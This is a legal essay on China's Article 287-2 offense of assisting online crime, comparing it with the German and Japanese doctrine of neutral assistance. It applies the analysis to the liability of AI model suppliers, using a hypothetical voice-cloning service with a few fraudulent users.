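# Neutral assistance and Article 287-2 of China's Criminal Law: when AI providers are liable for their users' crimes

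## What Article 287-2 punishes

Article 287-2 of China's Criminal Law makes it a crime to help others commit crimes through information networks. A person commits the offense by supplying something an online criminal needs, such as a server, an advertisement or a way to move money, while knowing what the customer is doing. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Chinese lawyers shorten the official name to *bangxin zui* (帮信罪), roughly "the assistance offense".

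Article 287-2 dates from 2015 and names the services that hosting companies, advertisers and payment firms provide. Since 2020, the typical defendant has instead been someone who sold or lent a bank card. Suppliers of AI models and tools raise the original problem again because, like those companies, they serve large numbers of strangers, a few of whom are criminals. Their natural defense is neutral assistance (中立帮助行为), a doctrine from German and Japanese law about when help given in the ordinary course of business should go unpunished.

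### Accessories before 2015

Chinese law punished helpers long before Article 287-2 existed. Article 25 of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China*, as hosted by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), defines joint crime as an intentional crime that two or more people commit together. Someone who knowingly helps a swindler is therefore guilty of fraud as an accessory. Courts sentence each person according to their role, and Article 27 requires them to give a lighter sentence, or none, to anyone whose role was secondary or auxiliary.

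This scheme assumes a relationship between the helper and the principal. Qin Xuena (2022) describes the traditional relationship as "point-to-point": the accessory helps a particular person, intends to help that person, and normally has some understanding with them. The relationship is weaker online, where one supplier serves many users it has never met and shares no plan with them. The supplier may also do more damage in total than any single user does.

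The other difficulty was proving joint crime. In *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪的适用困境及其克服*, an article on the difficulties of applying the offense, Yu Gaizhi and Chen Bowen (2025) use a commentary on the 2015 amendment to reconstruct its aims. Online crime had split into separate trades, and prosecutors could rarely prove an agreement between their members. Some helpers also earned more than anyone else in the chain. On this reading, the legislature wanted to punish helpers without requiring proof of joint crime, and to set a penalty that fitted their actual role.

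Wang Lin (2016), in *网络犯罪参与行为刑事责任模式的教义学塑造*, disagreed that the old law had failed, and argued that the worry about penalties came from reading German and Japanese categories into a code built differently. In Wang's account, those systems tie the sentence closely to the label, so an accessory gets less than a principal, while the Chinese code treats what a person did and how much it mattered as separate questions. A platform that spreads one user's obscene video to a huge audience can therefore be an accessory by function and still receive the sentence of a leading offender. This is a good answer on sentencing, but it helps less when there is no identifiable principal. Wang also had to loosen other parts of accessory doctrine to cover cases where the parties had no agreement or where the users' own acts were too minor to be crimes.

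### The text of the article

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted the amendment containing Article 287-2 on August 29, 2015, by 153 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions, according to NPC Observer's *Amendment (IX) to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). The amendment took effect on November 1 that year. The Chinese text, in CECC's *Ninth Amendment to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), defines the whole offense in one sentence.

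The supplier must know (明知) that another person is using information networks to commit a crime, and must provide help for that crime. The article lists two kinds of help. One is technical support, such as internet access, server hosting, online storage and communication transmission. The other is business help, such as advertising and payment settlement. Each list ends in 等 ("and the like"), so the article can also cover services that were not yet sold in 2015.

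Knowingly helping is an offense only if the circumstances are "serious" (情节严重). The penalty is a fine, either alone or with up to three years in prison or one to six months of criminal detention. If a company commits the offense, the court fines it and punishes the managers and staff directly responsible as it would any individual. Under the article's final paragraph, if the same conduct is also another crime, the court convicts of whichever carries the heavier punishment. A host who knowingly helps a fraud ring can therefore be convicted of fraud, which carries up to life imprisonment.

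### Knowledge and seriousness in the 2019 interpretation

The article defines neither "know" nor "serious". The Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecution office, filled both gaps in October 2019 with a joint interpretation that lower courts must follow. Xie Tiantian (2026), in *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪“主观明知”认定规则检视*, a study of how courts establish knowledge, quotes its Article 11 in full. A court may find that a supplier knew, unless there is evidence to the contrary, if the supplier:

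1. carried on after a regulator gave notice;
2. received a report of abuse and did not perform its legal management duties;
3. dealt at a clearly abnormal price or in a clearly abnormal way;
4. provided programs, tools or other help specially for illegal or criminal use;
5. frequently used hidden connections, encryption, data destruction or false identities to escape supervision or investigation;
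6. helped someone else escape supervision or investigation;
7. acted in some other way that is sufficient to show knowledge.

The first item is very similar to a separate crime, the refusal offense in Article 286-1, which makes a network service provider liable for defying a regulator's order to correct a failure.

Article 12 lists the grounds for finding the circumstances serious, and any one of them is enough. Three are monetary thresholds: 200,000 yuan in payment settlement, 50,000 yuan in funds provided through advertising or similar means, or 10,000 yuan in illegal gains. The others are helping three or more people, helping again within two years of an administrative penalty for related conduct, serious consequences from the crime that the supplier helped, and a residual category of "other serious circumstances".

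Yu and Chen count the seriousness requirement among the real limits on the offense. It may be one for an individual, but a company with thousands of customers could pass the three-person threshold without noticing, and 10,000 yuan is a small amount of revenue for it. Such a company has to rely on the knowledge element for protection, so the courts' treatment of that element matters a great deal.

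### How bank cards stretched the knowledge rule

Xie divides the rule's history into five stages. In the first, from 2015 to 2019, the authorities read "know" strictly. In a model case from the period, a man surnamed Cheng and his company supported unlicensed copies of online games. Prosecutors showed that Cheng knew what the operators were doing and that their conduct amounted to criminal copyright infringement.

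The second stage began with Article 11. The drafters' commentary widened the article's fourth item to cover dealings that normal social life does not require. Under the commentary, a person found holding bank cards in several names was expected to explain why. Model cases published in the same month also lowered the mental element, so that a defendant only had to know that a payment interface or a bank card *might* be used for a crime.

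A national campaign against the trade in bank cards and phone cards, called "card-breaking" (断卡), then began in October 2020. In the third stage, official meeting minutes added repeated card sales to the signs of knowledge, but also required courts to weigh the defendant's experience, background and excuses. In the fourth stage, from 2021, selling or renting out five bank cards, or trading in twenty of other people's phone cards, was enough by itself to count as a serious circumstance. One defendant who had sold nine bank cards was sentenced to a year and ten months in prison. The fifth stage, which began in 2024, is a partial retreat.

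The number of cases rose after the campaign began. In a commercial database, Xie found 2 judgments for 2015, 194 for 2019, 3,402 for 2020 and 23,522 for 2021. The count for 2024 is 13,069, but courts began publishing fewer judgments in the second half of 2023, so the later figures can't establish that cases declined. By 2023 the offense ranked third among all types of criminal case, according to Supreme People's Court research cited by Yu and Chen.

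Xie searched 18,504 judgments up to July 2023 to see how courts applied the rule, and kept the 146 in which the parties seriously contested knowledge and the court addressed the dispute. In 98 of them, the court added facts to Article 11's list. A bank clerk's warning when the defendant opened the account could establish knowledge, as could the defendant's signature on the bank's standard notice. One court relied on the fact that the defendant had come across short-video app posts about the crackdown on card sales.

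A defendant surnamed Chen lent an account to a cousin's husband as a favor and received nothing for it. Seven fraud victims had paid 221,695 yuan into the account, and the court imposed three months' detention without directly addressing what Chen knew. A defendant surnamed Cao opened a bank card at the request of a daughter, who was doing a favor for a friend, and went to prison for eight months. Xie calls cases of this kind "help for help" and even "help for help for help." In Xie's view, the test in practice had become whether the defendant had provided a card and fraud money had reached it, and courts inferred knowledge from that result.

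Xie classified all 146 cases as some kind of overreach, so the sample shows how courts stretched the rule but not how often they did so. It does support Wang's 2016 warning that turning help into a full crime would create a new outer ring of people who help the helpers.

Xie's remedy relies on the distinction between a presumption and an inference in evidence law. Under a presumption, once the basic fact is proved, the judge must find knowledge, even if unconvinced, unless the defendant proves the opposite. Under an inference, the judge remains free to decide, and the defendant need only raise a reasonable doubt. Xie reads Article 11 as an inference because it provides that a court "may" (可以) find knowledge, and blames much of the expansion on officials and judges who treated it as a presumption. This reading of the text seems right, but it is less clear that correcting the error would change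 many outcomes, since a judge who thinks that a signed bank notice proves knowledge can reach the same result by freely evaluating the evidence.

### The July 2025 opinion

On July 28, 2025, the Supreme People's Court, the Supreme People's Procuratorate and the Ministry of Public Security issued a joint opinion on the offense. Under its Article 5, as Xie reports it, courts are to judge a defendant's knowledge cautiously and in light of all the circumstances. According to an explanatory article that Xie also cites, the opinion was meant to correct the practice, in some cases, of relying on the number of cards alone without checking whether fraud money had reached the cards.

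The opinion is harsher toward organizers. According to China Daily's *Guideline targets cybercrime enablers* (2025), the 16-article document treats using minors, students, or elderly or disabled people as a serious circumstance. It adds seven more such circumstances, including cross-border technical support and the use of deepfakes or other AI technologies to facilitate cybercrime. The AI item concerns people who use AI to help criminals. As China Daily reports it, the item does not make supplying an AI model an offense, and the other elements of Article 287-2, including knowledge, must still be met.

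Minors can receive leniency in some circumstances. According to court data in the same report, more than 80 percent of defendants in these cases were under 35, and a third were under 25.

It is too early to tell whether prosecutions have fallen as a result. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *最高人民检察院工作报告* (2026), its annual report to the legislature, reports 1.404 million prosecutions for all crimes in 2025, down 13.9 percent. That total does not separate out this offense, so it cannot show the effect of an opinion that came out in late July.

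### Must prosecutors prove the principal's crime?

Suppose a company hosts websites for forty swindlers abroad, its manager knows roughly what they do, and the police never identify any of them. Whether the manager is guilty depends on what kind of offense Article 287-2 creates, which Chinese scholars have argued about since 2015.

A leading view holds that the legislature made accessory conduct a crime in its own right (帮助行为正犯化), with the helper as its principal. This suits online crime, where one helper serves many users and the users disappear. Critics object that, on this view, courts could punish a helper severely when the underlying conduct was trivial or unproven. Many supporters therefore accept that the helper's liability still depends to some extent on an unlawful act by the person helped.

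Zhang Mingkai, a criminal law scholar, took the opposite view in a 2016 article that Yu and Chen summarize. Zhang argued that Article 287-2 is only a sentencing rule for accessories. The helper remains an accessory and cannot be convicted unless a principal has committed an unlawful act that fits the definition of a crime. This reading keeps the offense narrow and accessory law consistent. The obvious objection is that Article 287-2 would then add little, because Article 27 already gave accessories lighter sentences, and more flexibly.

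Jing Lijia (2025), in *On the Normative Attribute of the Offence of Aiding Cyber-related Criminal Activities*, treats the offense as separate from accessory law. Jing studied 1,796 judgments from one city in central China and classes the crime as a "substantive preparatory offence", meaning that the law punishes preparing the way for harm as a wrong in itself. Jing would judge it by the standards for that type of offense and would distinguish organized helpers from those who show no sign of organization. On this view, the case against the hosting manager would depend much more on what the manager did and knew than on what the police can establish about the forty swindlers.

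Under any of these positions, it also matters what "crime" means in Article 287-2. Many Chinese crimes, including fraud, require a minimum amount, so forty small swindles may include no complete crime. Wang records two readings. One requires conduct that meets every element of a named offense. The other also covers conduct of the criminal type that falls short of the minimum amount or was committed by someone too young to be responsible.

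The 2019 interpretation settles part of this. A paragraph of Article 12, quoted by Yu and Chen, covers cases where objective conditions make it impossible to verify that the conduct of the people helped amounted to a crime. The helper is still guilty if the total reaches five times one of the monetary thresholds, or if the consequences are especially grave. The fivefold thresholds are one million yuan in payments, 250,000 yuan in advertising funds or 50,000 yuan in illegal gains. The hosting manager could be convicted under the illegal gains threshold.

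No theory fits this paragraph well. If the article were only a sentencing rule for accessories, nobody could be guilty unless a principal's crime had been established. If the offense were fully independent, it would need no exception and no multiplier. Yu and Chen read the paragraph as a true exception to the rule that prosecutors must first verify the principal's crime. The interpretation's drafters, in commentary cited by Xie, also expect verification. In *网络空间中犯罪帮助行为的类型化*, a study of first-instance judgments, Deng Jinting found no clear judicial standard on the point and argued that courts should at least verify that the assisted conduct was unlawful. The safest statement of current law is that the prosecution must ordinarily prove what the principal did, but the principal need not be caught or convicted.

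The same uncertainty affects the choice between this offense and the more serious one. Shi Xiongwen (2025), in *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪的类型化分析与司法适用*, argues that a helper who conspired with the swindlers commits fraud, while one who merely knew what they were doing commits the assistance offense. An empirical study that Yu and Chen cite is consistent with this. It found no convictions under Article 287-2 where the helper and principal had communicated about the specific crime. Other scholars reply that knowledge and a causal contribution have always been enough to make someone an accessory, even without an agreement. If they are right, the three-year maximum protects a supplier much less than it appears to. In the judgments that Yu and Chen collected, some courts convicted helpers of fraud, some of the assistance offense, and some of both, although the help was similar.

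### The catch-all charge

Chinese lawyers call a vague offense that prosecutors can fit to almost anything a "pocket crime" (口袋罪). Article 287-2 is understandably called one because its lists of help are open-ended, Articles 11 and 12 each end with a catch-all item, and Yu and Chen count 16 situations in official documents from which a court may find knowledge. Jing reports that the debate has gradually shifted from the offense's nature to whether to keep it.

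Feng Weiguo and Chen Benzheng (2024), in *双层区分制对网络犯罪帮助行为认定的纠偏与重构*, come close to proposing that the article be abolished. They argue that courts should avoid it unless it is strictly necessary and should treat online helpers as participants in joint crime, assessing function and weight separately, as Wang had defended. This would again tie a helper's liability to a principal's act. It would also expose helpers to the penalties for fraud, reduced only by the code's leniency for secondary offenders, so it is not obviously milder for everyone covered by the present law.

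Those who would keep the offense want to sort its cases better. Xie proposes administrative penalties for people who merely hand over their own cards, and prosecution for organized dealers. Jing distinguishes organized from unorganized helpers with a similar aim. Both proposals respond to the card cases and offer little guidance on a legitimate company with some criminal customers.

Yu and Chen do address suppliers of services, grading their help by how far the principal's crime depends on it. They put internet access and hosting in the strongest class because, they argue, the crime could not go ahead without them. Payment and storage come next, then advertising and communications. This grading is awkward because it weighs most heavily on the suppliers whose business looks most innocent. Hosting is indispensable to a fraudulent website, but it is also among the most ordinary services on the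 internet, and any particular host is easy to replace.

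## When ordinary business help becomes a crime

A hardware shop clerk sells a screwdriver to a customer who plans a burglary, and the customer uses it to break into a house. Toyota Kanehiko (2012) uses this case in *幇助犯における「線引き」の問題について*, an article on line-drawing in accessory law, to introduce neutral assistance, which is ordinary work that also helps someone commit a crime.

Putzke (2014) quotes a definition under which help is neutral if the helper would have done the same for anyone else in the principal's position. The clerk who sells the burglar a screwdriver meets this definition, because the clerk would sell it to any customer. A friend who lends the burglar a crowbar for the job isn't giving neutral help, because the burglary is the reason for the loan.

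The clerk needs a special doctrine because the ordinary rules on accessories are broad. German law counts any act that furthers the principal's crime as help, even if the crime would have happened without it, and Japanese law is similar. According to Itayama (2026), *再論 Winny事件*, a reappraisal of the Japanese case described below, the shop risks a conviction for aiding theft as soon as it sells the tool with the required intent. Itayama traces the dispute over this result back to nineteenth-century Germany. According to Yao Wanqin (2017), *中立的帮助行为与客观归责理论*, hardly anyone still wants to punish all such help, because doing so fits badly with a free market. Scholars now disagree about which sales to exempt and why.

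### What the seller knows

One answer depends on the seller's state of mind. A 2025 worksheet from the Universität Tübingen lists the German scholar Claus Roxin among the supporters of this view. It distinguishes a helper who knows what the principal is going to do from one who merely accepts that a crime is possible. It also matters whether the help has a "criminal sense-relation" (deliktischer Sinnbezug), meaning that it is useful to the principal only for committing the crime and the helper knows this.

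German courts apply a version of this distinction, which the Federal Court of Justice set out in full in a decision of July 16, 2025 (BGH 2025). If the principal aims exclusively at committing a crime and the helper knows it, the help is always punishable, because it has lost its "everyday character" and become an act of solidarity with the offender. If the helper does not know how the principal will use the help and only thinks a crime possible, the help is usually not punishable. It is punishable, however, if the helper saw such a high risk of crime that helping amounted to taking up the cause of a person recognizably inclined to commit one.

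If the customer tells the clerk, "I'm going to break into the house across the road tonight," and the clerk still sells the screwdriver, the clerk is an accessory. The clerk is not an accessory if the customer merely seems nervous and pays in coins. If the customer asks which screwdriver forces a window most quietly, the clerk probably falls within the exception, although the formula sets no threshold for the risk.

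The court used the same formula in 2000, in a decision reported in the online journal HRR-Strafrecht. The defendant worked at a bank and helped customers move money abroad anonymously. The customers did not want to pay tax on their investment income. According to teaching materials from TU Dresden, the transfers came to 2,336,422 Deutschmarks, and the customers evaded 116,404 marks in income tax between 1993 and 1995. Transferring money abroad is everyday business for a bank, but doing it anonymously is much harder to explain as ordinary service.

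The main weakness of the knowledge test is that it gives sellers a reason not to ask questions. If two clerks make the same sale at the same price, only the one who heard about the customer's plan is guilty. Some subjective theories also require a wish to promote the crime, which is normally absent when people practice their occupation, according to a teaching outline from FU Berlin. Under those theories, even the clerk who heard the whole plan would not be liable, because the clerk only wanted to sell a screwdriver.

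The formula is also hard to apply to businesses with many customers, because it assumes one helper and one principal. A chain that sells a million screwdrivers can be practically certain that burglars will use some of them, yet it knows nothing about any particular buyer, so it is unclear whether the chain has certain knowledge or only awareness of a possibility.

### What the sale is worth without the crime

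Other tests start with the act. Under social adequacy, help within the normal range of social life is not the kind of conduct that accessory law forbids. Professional adequacy applies the same idea to the accepted practices of a trade. Selling screwdrivers to the public clearly passes both tests. But if the test excludes what the clerk knows, it also protects a clerk who has heard the plan, and if it includes that knowledge, it becomes the same as the knowledge test. The German court in effect included knowledge in a 2020 decision, also reported by HRR-Strafrecht, when it held that knowingly helping someone whose only aim is to commit a crime is no longer socially adequate.

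Regulation is one way to keep the two apart. *论网络中立帮助行为的可罚性* (You Haomin, 2024) starts from the helper's state of mind but makes compliance with the relevant regulations the only objective ground for exemption. This gives a licensed payment company a standard to follow, but it is little help in the clerk's case, because no regulation covers how a hardware shop should deal with suspicious customers, so the shop complies automatically.

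Objective imputation requires that the helper created a legally disapproved risk and that the result realized that risk. Yao would punish neutral help only if both conditions are met. In the burglary, the second is clearly met because the screwdriver opened the window. The first brings back the original problem of when ordinary help becomes criminal. Selling a screwdriver to a stranger creates no disapproved risk, but most lawyers would hesitate to say the same if the clerk had just seen the customer trying to force the window opposite, even though the only difference is what the clerk had seen. One could instead argue that this sale added almost nothing to the risk because the customer could have bought the tool next door, but that reasoning would also excuse a getaway driver whom the burglar could easily have replaced.

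Under the German court's own objective limit, help is not punishable if it would be useful to the principal even without the crime. In the 2025 case, the managing director of a building firm had hired subcontractors run by a man he knew was not paying social insurance contributions for his workers. The lower court treated the hiring as criminal help, along with renting rooms for the workers and recommending a tax adviser. The BGH disagreed, because all of this was useful to a real construction business that did not exist solely to commit crimes.

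The court nonetheless upheld the director's guilt on three counts. The subcontractor regularly replaced one company with another to hide the unpaid contributions, and each time the director moved the building contracts to the new company. The director also kept disguised records of hours worked that contradicted the official billing arrangement. Neither is normal practice for a builder. The court overturned a fourth conviction because the lower court had identified no specific act of help, only a continuing business relationship.

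This is the most useful of the objective tests because it separates the parts of one business relationship. It works less well for a single sale, such as a screwdriver. If the customer is a carpenter who also burgles houses, the screwdriver has a meaning outside the crime, so the clerk should go free even after hearing the plan. It has no such meaning if the customer wants it only for the burglary. The tool and the sale look the same to the clerk in both cases, so a conviction still depends on what the clerk knew about the customer.

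### Tools released to everyone

Toyota distinguishes two features of the Japanese case about Winny, a file-sharing program. The program had both lawful and unlawful uses, like the screwdriver, and its developer released it to many unidentified people at once. The hardware clerk at least meets the burglar, but someone who releases a free program, like a developer who publishes an AI model, normally never meets the users.

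Winny let users exchange files anonymously without a central server. Its author released the first trial version in May 2002, kept publishing improved versions, and told users on the website not to exchange illegal files. In September 2003, one user made 25 video games available through Winny and another shared two films. Prosecutors charged both users with copyright offenses and the author with aiding them.

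The three courts that heard the case applied different tests, according to the Supreme Court of Japan's *2009 (A) 1900* (2011). The trial court considered how people actually used the program and what the program's author knew and thought about that use, then convicted the author and imposed a fine of 1.5 million yen. The Osaka High Court acquitted, holding that someone who publishes value-neutral software is an accessory only if they recommend using it exclusively or mainly for crime. The Supreme Court found no basis for that requirement in the Penal Code but upheld the acquittal.

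Its own rule starts from the danger of discouraging software development. The general possibility of misuse is not enough, even if the author accepts that possibility and someone does misuse the program. The author becomes an accessory in either of two situations, provided that a user then actually commits the infringement:

- the author releases the program while aware of, and accepting, a specific and immediate risk of infringement;
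- it is highly probable that a wide range of those who obtain the program will infringe, "to a level where their use cannot be tolerated as exceptional", and the author is aware of this and accepts it.

Courts judge the probability in the second situation from the nature of the program, its actual use and the way the author provides it.

The first situation clearly did not apply. On the second, the evidence suggested that about 40 percent of the files on the network were copyrighted works that users were exchanging without permission. Winny also made infringers hard to detect, and anyone could download it for free. The court accepted that, objectively, infringing use was no longer exceptional. The developer knew that some users were infringing and that their number was growing, had read magazine articles describing Winny as safe from arrest, and had downloaded many files that were presumably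 copyrighted. The majority still found too little evidence that the developer had recognized and accepted infringement on that scale, and gave weight to the constant warnings. One judge dissented.

Under this rule, liability depends on what a seller knows about the proportion of customers who use the product for crime, rather than what it knows about any one customer. The screwdriver chain is therefore safe, because burglars are a tiny share of its customers however many screwdrivers they buy. A shop loses that protection if it knows that its lock-opening kits go mostly to burglars. The court set no percentage, though, and left a wide gap between how the product was actually used and what its author could be proved to have understood about that use. A developer who collects detailed usage statistics would find it much harder to rely on that gap.

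Chinese writers have not always described the case accurately. Qin says Winny's author was acquitted because the software was not specially or mainly for illegal use, and contrasts this with the conviction in the Chinese Kuaibo case. That explanation loosely follows the Osaka court's reasoning, which the Supreme Court rejected. Gao Lei, in *论P2P共享服务提供者的刑事责任*, proposes three criteria for file-sharing services: the ratio of unlawful to lawful use, whether the provider encouraged unlawful use, and the cost of preventing it. The cost criterion is a sensible addition because a company with a central server can often remove a file, while Winny's author had no server to remove files from.

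### Does Article 287-2 leave room for neutral help?

In Germany and Japan, these tests limit a general rule on accessories, but China has a separate offense that lists ordinary services as examples of criminal help. In *刍议中立帮助行为的刑法规制*, Qu Mu (2021) reads the 2015 amendment as making neutral help a separate crime. Qu does not welcome this, and would still treat such helpers as accessories unless accessory law cannot deal with them or the help does independent harm. Ouyang Benqi (2018) is less troubled, arguing in *论网络环境下著作权侵权的刑事归责* that a provider that knowingly serves criminal copyright infringers is an accessory to their crime, even if its service is called neutral.

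Several scholars wanted a broad exemption. Wang Huawei's comparative study of network providers' criminal liability, *网络服务提供者的刑法责任比较研究* (2016), reports two of them. Chen Hongbing argued in 2008 and 2009 that internet access, online platforms and file-sharing software are all neutral business. Zhou Guangquan wrote in 2015 that companies providing access, hosting, storage and transmission are neutral and should not be liable. The study also quotes Che Hao, who warned in 2015 that making companies do the work of internet police could suffocate the industry.

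Zhou's exemption is hard to reconcile with the enacted text. The technical support listed in Article 287-2 consists of the services Zhou would exempt, so a blanket exemption would leave that half of the article with almost nothing to cover. Liang Genlin's 2017 position, which Qin presents as the mainstream one, is easier to defend. Liang holds that network providers run neutral businesses but also have duties to control risk, so neutrality is not an absolute defense and the task is to limit which neutral help courts punish.

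Most proposals limit liability through the word "know" (明知). Li Ying's 2023 article in *Evidence Science*, *“帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪”明知推定之风险与对策*, gives the fullest argument. Li describes two patterns of online help. In one, an indifferent supplier serves many separate users; in the other, participants in a criminal chain have a tacit understanding. In both, helper and principal communicate little or not at all, so their communication cannot be used to distinguish a business from a criminal. Network access and payment settlement are typical neutral businesses that always carry some risk of misuse. Li therefore uses knowledge to make the distinction and counts only definite knowledge, which excludes suppliers who merely might have known or should have known.

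Li would also abandon presumptions of knowledge, because they cannot exclude suppliers who merely might have known. Like Xie, Li would have judges infer knowledge from the evidence in each case. This test requires more for a conviction than German law does, because it makes no exception for helping someone recognizably inclined to crime. The clerk whose customer asks how to force windows quietly would be acquitted unless the evidence proved that the clerk actually knew of the burglary. The test would also give businesses more reason to avoid learning about their customers' crimes.

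Others would adjust the mental element or add to it. Liu Xianquan (2016), in *互联网金融平台的刑事风险及责任边界*, would interpret "know" differently for an online lending platform's investors and its borrowers. For liability, Jing's 2020 article on illegal fundraising, *非法集资犯罪共犯范围的过度扩张及其匡正*, requires knowledge, a shared understanding with the principal, and a willingness to see the harm occur. The help must also lack social adequacy, and there must be outward signs that the helper was seeking illicit gain. Jing's test would normally protect a clerk who sold the screwdriver at the usual price.

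The text of Article 287-2 better supports the narrower reading. It requires knowledge that another person is using information networks to commit a crime, which most naturally means a crime that someone is actually committing. Knowing that a large customer base must include some criminals does not fit those words. But the word "know" does not settle how much the supplier must know about the crime, and in the bank card cases some courts have accepted very little as proof of knowledge.

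### Limits for different kinds of network provider

Wang Huawei thinks much of this debate is too general, because "network service provider" covers businesses with very different degrees of control over what their users do. Wang would borrow four classes of provider from German and EU law as it stood in 2016, each with its own limit of liability.

| Class | What the provider does | When it avoids liability |
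|---|---|---|
| Content | Publishes its own material | No special protection; the general law applies |
| Access | Connects users or carries their data | It did not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the content |
| Caching | Makes automatic, temporary copies to speed up delivery | It left the material unchanged, followed the rules on access and updating, and promptly removed its copy on learning that the original had gone or that an authority had ordered removal |
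| Storage | Keeps material for users | It did not know of the illegal material, or promptly removed or blocked it after finding out |

Under German law, an access provider also loses its protection if it deliberately works with a user to break the law. The classes are based on the principle that a provider's responsibility begins earlier the closer it is to the information. Providers in the last three classes have no general duty to monitor users.

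Under this scheme, neutral assistance still has some use for access providers, because their technology is plainly neutral and they can hardly inspect everything they carry. It does not protect caching and storage companies that know of illegal material, because they control the space where it is stored and can delete it. Wang Huawei criticizes Article 287-2 for applying the same conditions and the same penalty to all the services it lists.

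Chinese law has no equivalent for crimes in general, so Wang Huawei wants courts to use the classes when interpreting existing offenses. But the same study documents that Chinese regulations already impose broad duties to supervise content. A 2012 decision of the national legislature, for example, requires providers to manage what users publish, and to remove and report prohibited information they discover. A judge would find it hard to read a European exemption from monitoring duties into that system. The classes also leave out people who only supply tools, such as Winny's author, who published the program but did not connect its users or cache or store their files.

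### Whether neutral assistance is a category at all

Wang Huawei later became skeptical of the whole doctrine, arguing in *中立帮助行为的解构与重建* (2020) that "neutral assistance" only describes help given while doing a job and is not by itself a reason to acquit. Wang argues that courts should instead weigh whether the helper created a risk, how closely the help was connected with the crime in time and place, what the industry's norms required, and whether the law could fairly expect the helper to act differently.

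Lin Dao (2025), in *論幫助犯的歸責基礎*, a Taiwanese article on the basis of accessory liability, makes a more radical objection. Lin argues that neutral cases only expose a defect in the law on accessories generally, which has never explained what connects an act of help to the principal's wrong, and that "furthering" the crime and "raising the risk" of it are both such loose tests that courts can reach whatever result they like. Yan Erpeng (2019) makes a related complaint in *帮助犯因果关系*, which criticizes the habit of replacing causation with mere promotion of the crime. Lin adds that German courts, lacking a clear objective requirement, have to decide neutral cases on the helper's state of mind alone. That is a fair description of the screwdriver case, but it is overstated in light of the 2025 building case, where the court used an objective limit to exclude the hiring, the rooms and the tax adviser.

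Under Lin's replacement, which applies to all helpers, help is criminal if it is enough to change the principal's plan and thereby raises the overall risk of the crime. Help that only fills in a condition of the original plan remains a permitted risk.

Suppose the burglar has decided to force the back window and needs a screwdriver. The clerk who sells one supplies something the plan already requires and is not an accessory, even after hearing every detail. If the clerk warns that the window has an alarm and suggests a different tool for the cellar door, the clerk changes the plan and makes it more likely to succeed, and is therefore guilty. This distinction explains well why expert advice seems worse than a routine sale, and it spares courts from guessing what the clerk was thinking.

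A drawback of Lin's test is that a shopkeeper may knowingly equip a burglar, which German courts would punish if the burglary was the buyer's only purpose. The test would also excuse a lookout whom the burglar had planned from the beginning to hire, because whoever takes the job only fulfills a condition of that plan. Almost any criminal lawyer would call the lookout an accessory. Lin's theory would need a further distinction to convict the lookout but acquit the shopkeeper, and the obvious one is that the shopkeeper sells screwdrivers to everybody.

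## Whether suppliers of AI models and tools fall under Article 287-2

A hypothetical company runs a voice-cloning service. A customer uploads a short recording of someone speaking and types a text, and the service returns audio of that voice reading the text. The company has 50,000 users, who each pay 100 yuan a month. Most of them make audiobooks or game dialogue. Three are fraudsters, who clone the voices of people's children and phone the parents to ask for money. The company sells to everybody on the same terms, as the hardware shop does, but unlike the shop it stores what its customers produce and can close their accounts.

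### Whether a model counts as technical support

A company that runs a model on its own servers and delivers the results over the internet provides a service close to server hosting, which Article 287-2 names as technical support. The article's list is also open-ended. The July 2025 opinion's item on deepfakes further supports treating such a service as technical support.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is less like the listed services because users download the file and run it on their own computers, and the publisher need not do anything more. A court could still call this technical support in the ordinary sense. But the listed services are all ongoing, and a supplier can stop providing them, so there is a fair argument for excluding a one-time release.

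### Three fraudsters among 50,000 users

Helping three people is enough by itself to make the circumstances serious, which is a very low threshold for a business of any size. The three fraudsters are 0.006 percent of the company's users, and at the same rate a service with five million users would have 300 fraudsters.

The monetary thresholds are harder to meet. The company doesn't settle payments or place advertisements for the fraudsters, so only the threshold of 10,000 yuan in illegal gains matters. If all three subscribe for a year at the normal price, the company earns 3,600 yuan from them. If each had a business plan costing 400 yuan a month, it would earn 14,400 yuan and pass the threshold.

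The three fraudsters may not all count, though. Helping a fraudster whom nobody at the company suspects is no offense, so a court should exclude that person when measuring how serious the offense was. If the company knows about only one, it has knowingly helped one person and earned 1,200 yuan. The thresholds are therefore easy to meet if general awareness of misuse counts as knowledge, and much harder to meet if the company must know about each fraudster. In the second case, prosecutors would probably have to show that the one known fraudster caused serious consequences.

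The company also has some protection if the police cannot verify what the three users did. The threshold for illegal gains is then five times the usual amount, or 50,000 yuan. The three subscriptions bring in far less than that, so a conviction would require especially grave consequences.

### What the company has to know

Anyone who sells voice cloning to 50,000 strangers knows that some of them will misuse it. On the narrower reading of "know", this general awareness does not meet the knowledge requirement of Article 287-2. Liu and Xu, in *The Structural Dilemma of AI-Driven Cybercrime* (2026), reach a similar conclusion about accessories generally, because prosecutors can rarely prove that a developer who sells to an unspecified market knew a buyer's intent. They would distinguish general-purpose tools from specialized ones, such as automatic generators of phishing emails, but admit that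 the boundary is unclear.

In a short conference paper, *Criminal Regulation of AI Crimes* (2025), Shi Jiaxin proposes applying Article 287-2 to AI with clearer rules on knowledge. Shi would also place the main criminal liability on developers who know that their technology may be used illegally and set up no mechanism to block the risk. Nearly every developer of a general-purpose model knows that it may be used illegally, so liability would depend almost entirely on safeguards. That may be a reasonable rule for a regulator, but the knowledge requirement would exclude almost none of these developers.

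Courts in the early cases usually had firmer evidence. Deng collected 21 first-instance judgments under Article 287-2 published up to September 2018. In ten, the supplier had agreed with an identifiable principal on the help and the payment. In eight more, the evidence showed or supported an inference that the supplier knew how the principal was using the help. Only three lacked an identified principal or any record of contact. However, none of the courts explained what "know" meant, and all the judgments predate the bank card campaign.

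Suppose the company installs a fraud detector that catches all three fraudsters and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest users. It flags about 503 accounts, so each flagged account has about a 0.6 percent chance of belonging to a fraudster. A flag gives the company a reason to look at the account, but not knowledge of a crime. If an employee then listens to the recordings and hears a dozen different children begging their parents for bail money, the company has knowledge under any reading of the word.

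A police notice that names an account has much the same effect, because continuing after an official notice is one of the listed grounds for inferring knowledge. The company is not criminally liable for help it gave before it knew, but it could be for any recordings it makes for that account afterwards.

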